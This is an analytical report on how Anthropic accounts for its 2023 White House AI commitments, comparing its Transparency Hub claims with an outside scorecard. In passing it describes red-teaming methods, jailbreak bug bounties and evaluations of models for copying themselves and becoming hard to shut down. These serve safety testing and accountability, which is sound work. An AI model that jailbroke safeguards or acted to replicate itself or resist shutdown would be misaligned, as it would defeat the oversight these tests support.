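# How Anthropic's Transparency Hub accounts for the 2023 White House AI commitments

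## July 2023 to November 2024: the eight commitments and the page that tracked them

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, publishes a web page on how it is meeting its voluntary AI promises. This commitments page is part of the company's Transparency Hub, a section of its website that also holds reports on its models and figures on how it enforces its rules for users. The promises include the White House commitments, eight pledges on AI safety, security and trust that Anthropic and six other companies (Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023.

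*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. Breaking a pledge also carried no penalty. A company's own account is therefore a large part of the public record, and Anthropic uses its commitments page as part of that record. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a self-report filed under an international reporting scheme, answers a question about how the company classifies AI risks by sending the reader to that page.

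### The eight commitments

The text of July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has three headings. Under safety, the companies promised to:

1. Test their models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm. Both staff and independent experts should take part. The tests should give serious attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.
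2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and set up or join a forum for shared safety standards.

Under security:

3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run the model if someone steals them. This includes giving access only to staff whose jobs require it, and running a program to detect insider threats.
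4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through prizes, contests or a bug bounty (a standing program that pays for such reports).

Under trust:

5. Help people tell when AI made a piece of audio or visual content, through watermarking, which embeds a signal in the content itself, or provenance data, which records where the content came from. The companies also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made something. Text is not covered.
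6. Publish reports on significant new models, with their capabilities, limitations, proper and improper uses, safety evaluations and effects on society.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI for students, workers and citizens.

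Some of these pledges are far easier to check than others. For example, it is easy to tell whether a company has published a report with its new model. But the second pledge is only to "work toward" sharing information, and in the detail of the seventh the companies "commit generally" to things like protecting children. Wang and colleagues ask how much protection is enough, and the White House text has no standard for deciding that.

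Most of the pledges also don't require a company to publish anything. According to Wang and colleagues, only the sixth does, though the first also commits companies to disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures in the public reports that the sixth calls for. A company could still guard its model weights perfectly, or tell governments everything it knew about a dangerous capability, and publish nothing about it. An outsider couldn't distinguish that company from one that had done neither.

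### Which models, and for how long

A scope clause in the July text limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model at the time, therefore fell outside the promises on testing and reporting. Those promises would first apply to a later model, if it was more powerful than everything already released.

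"Current" is ambiguous here. If it means July 2023, the clause covers every later model stronger than GPT-4. If it means the time of each release, a company could release the second-best model in the world and the clause wouldn't apply to it.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The text for that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the wording to compare new models with the most advanced model of "the company making the commitment". For Anthropic this test is clearer and probably stricter, because a new Claude model is in scope if it beats the best earlier Claude, whatever OpenAI or Google has released. A smaller, cheaper model released after Anthropic's flagship stays out of scope under both versions.

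The September text contains nothing on whether the new clause bound the first seven signers. Wang and colleagues treat the clause as a change to the commitments as a whole and give it as one reason for judging each company on its flagship model. The September text is also a little softer in places. Signers agree to give attention to the listed red-teaming risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing are subject to privacy law and existing contracts.

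The scope clause applies to five of the eight pledges, those on red-teaming, model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarking and public reports. In the details of each, the White House refers to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The pledges on information sharing, societal-risk research and addressing society's greatest challenges have no such limit.

Both versions state, in identical words, that the companies intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Neither version sets an end date or makes the commitments lapse when a new president takes office. This became an issue in early 2025, when the White House commitments disappeared from Anthropic's page a few weeks after the Biden administration left office.

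### The first checks

Journalists were the first to check on the commitments, on the anniversary in July 2024. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done about each one. Anthropic and five others replied; Inflection did not. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found real steps on red-teaming and watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The companies' brief answers are a useful record of what they were willing to claim, but prove little about what happened inside them.

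The Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also from the first anniversary, was harsher. It called adherence "patchy" and criticized OpenAI for leaving problems with its models out of its bug bounty. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the first commitment mentions. The bounties of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

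Anthropic is not on that list, and the article contains no specific finding about it, good or bad. That is weak evidence in the company's favor. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher behind much of the criticism, said that the companies had repeatedly failed to meet commitments, and he made no exception for Anthropic. He also argued that most companies technically met most of the pledges, because the wording was loose enough for a minimal effort to pass. If that is right, whether a company "complied" is not a very useful question, since even a bounty that ignores most model flaws arguably complies.

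Four months later Anthropic gave another account of its work on the White House pledges to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reports Anthropic's statement that outside experts at the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test AI models, examined its newest models before launch. The UK institute had tested the latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute. For the eighth commitment, Anthropic pointed to the drug company Pfizer and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, which were using Claude in work on cancer. Miller noted that no company's update used the word "audit". Miller also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, had recently called for mandatory safety testing of powerful AI systems within the next year or so, which suggests that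 he did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

### The launch of the page

By then Anthropic had put up its own page. The news site People of Color in Tech gives the page's original name as "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" and quotes Anthropic's description of the project as "raising the bar on transparency" (*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). MLex reported the launch on 26 November 2024 but called the page the "Voluntary Commitment Hub". Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, counted 72 promises Anthropic had made over the previous 16 months.

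Anthropic's policy chief told Swift that the point was to "Walk the walk when you talk the talk", and that the effort could be the start of standard-setting for AI providers. The company asked other AI developers for feedback. So from the beginning, the page was both an account of Anthropic's own conduct and a model that Anthropic hoped competitors would copy.

The White House pledges are one of eight sets on the page. Anthropic also lists:

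- the G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, for organizations that develop advanced AI
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024
- the Seoul AI Business Pledge
- the Munich accord on AI and elections
- child-safety principles from the organization Thorn
- a separate set of White House commitments, from 2024, on image-based sexual abuse
- the Christchurch Call, on terrorist and violent extremist content

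These pledges overlap a good deal, and Anthropic says that is why it arranged the page by theme instead of by pledge. The themes are risk assessment, security and privacy, public awareness and societal impact, followed by sections on sexual abuse imagery, elections and extremism. Each passage describes a company practice, and most are followed by a "Related Commitments" line listing the pledges the passage addresses. The first passage, for instance, covers the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and the line below it lists the G7 code and both Seoul pledges.

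Wang and colleagues present the page as a promising practice that every major AI company could adopt, because it lets outsiders see which actions a company thinks fulfill each promise. They add that this does not settle whether Anthropic meets their standard or any standard the White House had in mind.

Because the page is arranged by theme, it is hard to notice when Anthropic has done nothing about part of a pledge. A list of the eight pledges with an answer under each would show a blank wherever an answer was missing. Here, a reader has to check the page against the text of each pledge. Anthropic also introduces the whole page as information on how it is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, without separating the ones it has met from the ones it is still working towards.

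### Dating the surviving copy

The surviving copy of this early version is marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", but that date can't be right for the whole text. Anthropic describes the launch of the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project on how people use Claude in their work, and the launch date on the current version of the page is February 2025. The company must have edited the page at least once without changing the date. A later copy from Anthropic is dated August 28, 2025, so the earlier one most likely comes from between February and August of that year.

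Much of the wording may still date from November 2024, because the topics in Swift's launch report (risk assessment and mitigation, security and privacy, public awareness) match the headings in the copy. But apart from the Economic Index, nothing in the copy shows which text Anthropic wrote at launch and which it added over the following months. The copy is good evidence of what the company claimed by mid-2025, but somewhat weaker evidence for 2024.

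The "Related Commitments" labels are a bigger nuisance. The 2023 White House commitments are fourth in the list at the bottom of the copy, but they don't appear in any of these labels. The only White House pledges that do are the 2024 ones on sexual abuse imagery.

The page may not have started out that way. Swift's count of 72 promises probably begins with the White House ones, since sixteen months before the launch is July 2023. Wang and colleagues also use risk assessment to show how the page handles overlapping pledges, and they name the White House commitments there alongside the G7 code and the Seoul safety commitments. In the surviving copy, the line under that passage lists the other two but not the White House commitments. Anthropic may have removed the White House labels when it took those commitments off the page in early 2025, then restored only the entry in the list. The labels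 may also never have been there.

Either way, the only method left is to match passages to pledges by subject:

| White House commitment | Closest passages in the surviving copy | Pledges in the "Related Commitments" lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Internal and External Risk Assessments | G7 code, both Seoul pledges |
| 2. Information sharing | Information Sharing on Risks and Threats | G7 code, both Seoul pledges |
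| 3. Model weights | Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards; Security During External Testing | G7 code |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Post-Deployment Monitoring | G7 code |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | Transparency of AI Generation | G7 code, Seoul AI Business Pledge |
| 6. Public reporting | Public Report on AI Systems | G7 code, both Seoul pledges |
| 7. Societal-risk research | Public Benefit Research and Support; Economic Impact Research; Protections for Personal Data | G7 code, Seoul AI Business Pledge |
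| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Public Benefit Research and Support; AI Education and Professional Development | G7 code, Seoul AI Business Pledge |

It is nearly obvious which parts of the page match the first six commitments. Matching the last two requires judgment, because one passage covers both Anthropic's research on discriminatory model outputs and its customers' work on cancer drugs, and the child safety material, which also belongs to the seventh commitment, appears elsewhere on the page under Thorn's principles.

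## Late 2024: the claims on testing, information sharing, security and vulnerability reports

Anthropic wrote every claim on its commitments page, so the page alone can't show whether the company kept its commitments. The most detailed outside check is the August 2025 scorecard by Wang and colleagues, which covers the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

### How the scores work

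The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. They took the wording of each indicator from the White House text. A company earns one point for each indicator it passes. For Anthropic, they judged the flagship model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. After collecting each company's main documents by hand, they used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more. Two of them then separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed any scores on which the two disagreed.

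The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which is only moderately better than chance. Companies passed slightly more than half of the indicators, so two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, and they refined their criteria as they went. Some of the points could easily have gone the other way, so the reason for each one is worth checking.

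A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what it promised, not that the company broke the promise. A one means that there is an adequate public description of what the company does, but usually nobody outside the company has checked it.

The researchers praised Anthropic's page as a model for other companies, but they don't cite it as a source for any of Anthropic's 30 scores. They relied on blog posts, model reports and other organizations' announcements. The scores therefore test whether evidence outside the page supports the claims on it. The researchers were less happy with some other companies' accounts. Meta, for instance, said it had met the information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models, and the researchers gave no credit for that because the material was already public.

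### Red-teaming

The first commitment is to red-team every major new model in scope, with help from independent experts. Anthropic's page lists nine techniques for assessing risk. It describes internal and external red-teaming for deception, jailbreaks and unexpected new abilities, and for misuse such as fraud or inciting violence. It also describes "policy vulnerability testing", in which staff probe in depth how Anthropic's models handle topics covered by its usage rules. For outside evaluation, Anthropic works with the UK and US AI Safety Institutes and with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

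Anthropic introduces this list with "we may employ the following techniques". Some entries are firmer, such as the statement that it tests new models thoroughly before release. But the pledge covers every major release in scope, and because of the "may", the passage would still be true if Anthropic skipped outside testing for a particular model. To check whether Anthropic kept the pledge, a reader would need to know which tests it ran on which model, and the page doesn't include that.

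Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic three points out of three. Only OpenAI did as well. The point for internal testing rests on a blog post from June 2024 in which Anthropic described four ways of red-teaming. Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, summarizes them:

- Experts in a field, such as national security, attack the model in depth. This can turn up subtle problems, but it is hard to scale and often finds isolated failures that reveal little about how safe the model is in ordinary use.
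- One AI model generates attacks on another, and developers then train the target to resist them. This is fast and covers many risks.
- Testers attack the model through images and other media as well as text.
- Members of the public take part in open events, which have more breadth than depth.

In the same post, Anthropic admitted that the industry has no standard practice for red-teaming, which makes it hard to compare models. This is also a problem for the commitments page, where "We employ red teaming" could describe a few afternoons of work or several months.

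The point for external testing rests on Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts and its part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 exercise that several other companies also joined. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes the biosecurity work. Anthropic published it only five days after making the White House pledge, so it must have done most of that work beforehand. This is good evidence that Anthropic red-teams its models, but no evidence that it does so because of the pledge.

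The third point, for covering every risk the pledge lists, is the doubtful one. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic addressed all the areas. But to justify Anthropic's point, they cite only national security, trust and safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They leave out self-replication and tool use, both of which the White House named. Amazon lost this point because the researchers found no evidence that it tested for those two risks, and Google lost it over tool use alone.

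Anthropic did have something to offer on self-replication. In an earlier statement, Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, it said that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested its systems for dangerous capabilities, such as gathering resources, copying themselves and becoming hard to shut down. Wang and colleagues also credit Anthropic, under a different commitment, with publishing test results on "autonomous replication" in its report on Claude 3.5. Putting all the evidence together gives a fuller picture:

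| Risk in the pledge | On the commitments page | In other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | A level of ability at which Anthropic would require stronger safeguards | Red-teaming with biosecurity experts |
| Hacking | On the list of risks Anthropic studies | Test results in the Claude 3.5 report |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Monitoring of "computer use" before the 2024 US election | Nothing cited |
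| Self-replication | "Autonomous capabilities", on the list of risks Anthropic studies | ARC's tests; test results in the Claude 3.5 report |
| Bias and discrimination | On the list of risks Anthropic studies | Test results in the Claude 3.5 report |

Tool use is the real gap, and it mattered by late 2024 because Claude had gained "computer use", the ability to operate a computer on a user's behalf. Anthropic mentions this feature only in its section on elections, where it describes watching for election-related requests and steering Claude away from actions like registering web domains. These safeguards don't show that anyone red-teamed the feature, though Anthropic may well have done so. Under the rule the researchers applied to Google, Anthropic would have scored two out of three, the same as Google, Meta and Nvidia.

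### Information sharing

The second commitment is about sharing information on risks, partly through a forum for safety standards. In the matching passage, Anthropic says it is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and that it works with the UK and US institutes on independent testing. Some of the other items listed fit the commitment only loosely. For example, Anthropic consults experts to improve its own risk assessments, which mostly brings information into the company.

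Anthropic scored four out of four, again matched only by OpenAI. The sources for all four points are pages from the Forum and from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. Unusually, none of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The pages show that Anthropic joined the Forum and signed an agreement with the government, but not what it told either of them.

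Anthropic's agreement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute dates from 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it set up a framework for giving the institute access to Anthropic's major new models before and after release. The two would also jointly research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its UK counterpart. OpenAI signed a similar agreement, and no other company earned the point for sharing with government.

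This lets the government look for dangerous capabilities itself, which is arguably better than waiting for a company to report them. But the pledge also covers things the institute might not find by testing a model, such as attempts by real users to get around safeguards, and NIST doesn't mention any duty for Anthropic to report those. Wang and colleagues go slightly beyond the announcement when they write that Anthropic "provides" the institute with new models, since NIST described only a framework for doing so. Anthropic did tell MLex in November 2024 that both institutes had examined its newest models before launch, which gives their wording some support.

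The evidence on sharing with other companies is weaker. Anthropic earned two points for its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, one for sharing information with companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The criteria for both points require sharing information that isn't public. However, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members signed their agreement to share such information only in March 2025, about three months after the cut-off for the scores.

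Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives the terms. Members may share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model
- worrying capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks

Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum had spent the previous year working out with its members' lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed, which suggests there was little routine sharing before then. A 2024 update from the Forum also suggests this, since it describes expert groups on biology, hacking and security, guidance on testing models, and a research fund of more than $10 million, but doesn't mention members exchanging confidential information about risks.

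The one concrete case involving Anthropic concerns several ways to jailbreak models. The Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about them after Anthropic published them, or perhaps shortly before. The Forum calls this a preliminary briefing and doesn't date it. The warning is the kind of sharing the pledge describes if it came before publication, but afterwards the other companies could have read the findings themselves.

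The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* states that by February 2026 members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, but it doesn't identify which company shared what.

All 16 companies received the last of the four points, for joining any forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US institute. At the end of 2024, two of the points therefore had solid support, and two depended on an assumption about what Forum members told each other. The promise was only to "work toward" sharing, which Anthropic had clearly done.

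### Security of model weights

Companies promised under the third commitment to limit access to unreleased model weights, watch for insider threats, and keep the weights in a secure environment. Each of these promises is an indicator.

The security passage describes controls designed for AI development, checks on suppliers, and regular reviews of how serious attackers, including foreign states, operate. Independent assessors evaluate the controls, and Anthropic makes the resulting documents available on a separate site. The passage also lists Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and some security features for business customers, which have little to do with preventing model theft. The word "weights" doesn't appear anywhere in the surviving copy. The heading includes "Insider Threat Safeguards", but the text below it doesn't mention insiders, and by July 2026 Anthropic had removed the phrase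 from the heading as well.

Anthropic makes the most relevant claim in a different passage, on security during outside testing. It says it protects its models with two-party controls, under which no employee can act without a second person's approval. It also checks each user's access and requires multifactor authentication, meaning more than one proof of identity. Outside evaluators use the model through an API, a connection that lets them send it requests without receiving the weights.

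Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic two points out of three. They gave one for a secure environment, based on a 2023 post in which Anthropic said it was implementing two-party controls and other good practices specifically to protect model weights. They gave the other for insider threats, based on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they read as indicating that an insider risk program exists as part of ASL-2, the second level on Anthropic's scale of safeguards. Anthropic had pledged a "robust" program, but the researchers cite no evidence of how well this one works.

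Even so, this was more than most companies disclosed. The researchers write that Anthropic was the only company to reveal an insider risk program and that eleven of the 16 scored zero on weight security. Their charts contradict this by giving Palantir, a data analytics company, all three points. That discrepancy explains why the paper gives two industry averages, 17% and 23%, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's score.

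Anthropic did not get the point for limiting access to model weights to staff who need it. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers tools for managing access, but the researchers found nothing in it about restricting access to the weights. The commitments page probably wouldn't have changed the result, because checking every user who gets access is different from giving access only to people who need it. But the researchers seem to have been stricter with Anthropic than with Google. They gave Google this point for access controls on its systems in general, although their criterion requires controls specific to weights.

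Outsiders can't verify most of this. Some of the secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a company's defenses would help a thief. Wang and colleagues partly accept that argument, but note that at least one company had disclosed enough to pass each of the three indicators. Anthropic could have written "only staff who need the weights for their work can reach them" without making a theft any easier.

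### Reports of flaws from outsiders

The fourth commitment lets companies either create bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or add AI systems to a bug bounty they already run. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company could keep the pledge in full and score only one out of two, as Google and Meta did after extending existing programs. Anthropic scored two out of two.

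Anthropic is more concrete about vulnerability reports than about the first three commitments. It lists a public disclosure policy with a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, and an email address where users can report safety problems and jailbreaks. It also runs two private bug bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. One covers safety problems in its models and the other ordinary security flaws.

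In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced an addition to the company's existing program, which paid invited researchers for finding safety issues in publicly released models. The new initiative gave them early access to an unreleased safeguard system. It offered up to $15,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards consistently across many topics. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The initiative focused on high-risk areas such as hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

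Anthropic explicitly tied this bounty to the White House commitments. The bounty also paid for jailbreaks. A month earlier, The Transformer had criticized three rivals' bounties for excluding them. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. That seems slightly too strong, since Anthropic says it was already paying for such reports by invitation, but Anthropic was at least early in doing so.

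Both of Anthropic's points come from this one announcement. The researchers gave the first for the invitation-only program and the second for its expansion to universal jailbreaks. The second point is generous, because that indicator is about adding AI systems to an existing bounty, and Anthropic's program covered AI from the start. But the pledge required only one of the two options, and Anthropic had clearly met it.

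The main limit was that researchers had to apply by 16 August, about a week after the announcement, and Anthropic chose whom to invite. Anyone else could still write to the safety address, but Anthropic mentions no payment for those reports. The company said it planned to open the program more widely later. In a follow-up, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it raised the top reward to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a newer safeguard system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The commitments page has no figures on how many people joined the bounties, what they found or how much Anthropic paid them.

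## Late 2024: the claims on watermarking, public reporting and research on societal risks

Anthropic earned 11 of the 12 points available on the first four commitments. Its scores on the last four ranged from full marks to zero.

### Watermarking

The fifth commitment asks companies to use watermarking or provenance data for AI-generated audio and visual content, provide tools for checking it, and work with others on a shared technical framework. The watermark or data should identify the service or model but doesn't have to identify the user. The White House exempted content people can easily recognize as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants.

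Anthropic's page covers watermarking in two sentences. Anthropic said that Claude could take in images as well as text but produced only text, and that the company worked across industry and academia to "explore and stay abreast of technological developments." It didn't name a project, a partner or a technical standard, so a reader can check only the claim about Claude's output.

An earlier statement, Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, also starts from the fact that Claude only generates text. It then cites the company's rules against passing off Claude's output as human work, and its classifiers, programs that scan users' prompts for violations. These measures may prevent some deception, but they don't help a reader tell where a piece of text came from.

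Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic four points out of four by default, because it made no audio or visual models. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks on this commitment, although only eight made such models.

The default makes sense for three of the points, because a company can't watermark images it doesn't make. The fourth is for working with industry peers and standards bodies on a technical framework, which a text-only company could do. Microsoft earned that point by co-founding the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a standard for provenance data, and OpenAI earned it by joining. Anthropic would probably have lost the point if the researchers had scored it on evidence. But companies pledged to do such work only "as appropriate", so one without image or audio models could argue that it had committed to very little.

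Anthropic later went beyond the pledge by watermarking text. According to its support pages, Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support the watermarks from the start. Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that the company designed the change to meet the EU's AI Act.

### Public reporting

The sixth commitment is to publish a report with every significant new model in scope. Anthropic says on the page that it publishes a "detailed model card or addendum" with each new release. A model card describes what a model can do, where it falls short and how the company tested it. In the page's section on sexual abuse imagery, Anthropic says it publishes a model card only with each new model family. The two statements are consistent if releases within a family get an addendum, as Claude 3.5 did.

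This is the easiest claim on the page to check, because anyone can open the documents. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic all seven points, and no other company got them all. They found the required material in two places:

| What the pledge asks for | Document | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Claude 3.5 addendum | Benchmark results |
| Limitations | Claude 3 model card | Areas for improvement |
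| Proper and improper uses (two points) | Claude 3 model card | Intended and unintended uses |
| Safety evaluations | Claude 3.5 addendum | Results on catastrophic harms, including autonomous replication and hacking |
| Societal risks | Claude 3.5 addendum | Tests for discrimination, stereotype bias and help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Adversarial testing | Claude 3.5 addendum | Results of red-teaming across different media |

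Several rivals lost points for leaving out results. Amazon and Google described their adversarial testing but didn't publish the results. Meta reported on hacking, child safety and weapons but not on fairness or bias. OpenAI lost two points for its reporting on limitations and appropriate uses.

The limitations point is the least well supported part of Anthropic's score. The criterion requires limitations specific to the model being scored, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers cite limitations from the Claude 3 model card. A reader has to assume that the newer model still had the same weaknesses. That is plausible for two closely related models, but a report on the newer model should state this explicitly.

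The page also lists the Responsible Scaling Policy and the usage policy under this heading. Both are public and useful, but neither reports on a particular model. Anthropic clearly fulfilled the pledge through its model cards.

### Research on societal risks

In the seventh commitment, companies promised to prioritize research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy. Anthropic says on its page that it researches discriminatory model outputs, election integrity and the effects of AI on society and the economy. The page gives no findings, but it links to a much more informative study of discrimination.

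#### The discrimination study

In December 2023, five months after the pledge, nine Anthropic researchers published the study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023). It examined whether Claude 2.0 would treat people differently by age, race or gender if used to make decisions about them.

The researchers had a language model write question templates about a wide range of decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, a visa or an organ transplant. Each question described a person and asked for a yes or no, and "yes" was always the good outcome for that person. The researchers reviewed 96 of these templates by hand and kept 70. They then filled in every combination of nine ages (from 20 to 100), three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 questions.

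For each question, the researchers recorded the probability *p* that Claude would answer "yes" and converted it to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A group's discrimination score is the difference between its log odds and those of a 60-year-old white man, estimated across all the questions. A score of zero means no discrimination. If the baseline man had a 50% chance of a "yes", someone from a group with a score of +1 would have a 73% chance.

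Claude favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and was less favorable to people over 60. When the researchers used names to suggest race and gender instead of stating them, the favoritism was much smaller, and for names associated with Black people it was no longer statistically significant. The overall pattern held when the researchers reworded the questions, though emotional wording made the bias larger.

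Telling Claude in the question that discrimination is illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, removed most of the effect. The average score fell to about 0.15, which would move a 50% chance to about 54%. Claude's decisions still correlated at about 92% with its original ones, so the instructions left its judgment largely intact.

The study has important limits. It used paragraph-long descriptions, whereas a real employer or bank might supply a full résumé or financial records. It left out characteristics such as religion, income and health, and didn't test combinations such as race and gender. The fix also depends on the person writing the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues showed customers how to reduce the bias but didn't show that Anthropic had removed it from Claude.

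Still, this is the best evidence on the page for the seventh commitment, because Anthropic published an unflattering result about its own product and released the questions so that others could repeat the test.

#### Public input and elections

Anthropic's other examples are less substantial. Constitutional AI is its method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, the company tried to include a wider range of views in those principles and trained a sample model on the result. Anthropic describes the aim as a "more globally representative" system. But according to Wang and colleagues, the participants were about 1,000 Americans, so the experiment tested public input in only one country. Anthropic also doesn't say on the page whether it used the public's principles in any Claude model it released.

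On elections, Anthropic worked with outside experts to test its models for misinformation, bias and deliberate abuse. It also put a banner on Claude's website that sent people with voting questions to official sources, and told Claude when its training data ended. The company says it released some of its automated election tests, which other developers could run on their own models. The page itself doesn't include any test results.

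#### The two lost points

Anthropic scored two out of four on this commitment, and the discrimination study did not raise its score. Wang and colleagues took all four indicators (trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and protecting children) from a single sentence in the pledge's details. None of them is about bias or discrimination, even though the pledge's title names both. Adobe's research on fairness didn't count as safety research either. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much Anthropic had done on the pledge's central topic.

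It got its two points for safety research, such as work on understanding what happens inside a model, and for reporting child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit.

The researchers wrote only that they had found no relevant evidence on privacy. Their criterion is whether a company has made efforts to reduce privacy risks in what its model generates or in how it stores user data. The page has a passage on personal data, in which Anthropic says that by default it doesn't train its models on anything users or customers submit, including users of the free version. It also says that outside evaluators use settings that prevent their content from being stored.

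OpenAI got the privacy point for documents about how it tries to minimize personal information in training and in what its models write. Anthropic's claim seems at least as strong, so Anthropic's zero is hard to defend if the passage was already online in 2024. Requiring research on privacy, as the pledge's title promises, would rule out a default setting, but it would count against OpenAI too. By July 2026 the default had changed, and the page told customers they could opt out of training through their account settings.

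Anthropic lost the other point on empowering trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a product. The researchers wanted a company to name such a team and show that it had enough resources and authority. They found that Anthropic stressed safety as a company-wide goal, but saw nothing about a particular team's authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's team reviewed products before launch, and Inflection's had the authority to block malicious users.

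Anthropic does name a Safeguards team on its page, which tests models against the usage policy, and says it can restrict or remove accounts in real time when it detects a violation. That comes close to what earned Inflection its point, except that Anthropic doesn't say who makes those decisions. It also doesn't disclose the team's size or budget, or whether the team can delay a release. Withholding this point seems reasonable.

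### Society's greatest challenges

The eighth commitment has three parts: using AI to address problems like climate change and cancer, supporting education and training, and helping the public understand AI. Anthropic scored zero out of three, its worst result.

For the first part, Anthropic mainly cites its customers:

- Pfizer was using Claude to gather scientific data and to find and check possible targets for cancer drugs.
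- BrainBox AI, a climate company, helped building operators cut energy costs by up to 25% and greenhouse gas emissions by up to 40%.
- Juni Learning, an education startup, had built Claude into a tutor for subjects such as math and reading.

A reader can confirm that these companies exist and perhaps that they use Claude, but not how much difference Claude made. The BrainBox figures, for instance, are results for the customer's technology as a whole, and "up to" means they are best cases.

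In their entry for Anthropic, Wang and colleagues don't discuss these customers and say only that they found no relevant evidence. The likely reason is that their criteria require a project to be driven by public benefit, not commercial gain. They applied this rule explicitly to Amazon, which had also pointed to customers working on drug development and energy use. Wang and colleagues called those services "commercial by nature" and gave Amazon no point.

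The White House text has no such rule. Companies agreed to "support research and development" of AI that can help meet these challenges, and the pledge's title includes both developing and deploying such AI. Selling Claude to a company that looks for cancer drugs is a way of deploying it for that purpose, so there is a good case that the Pfizer example counts under the pledge's plain wording.

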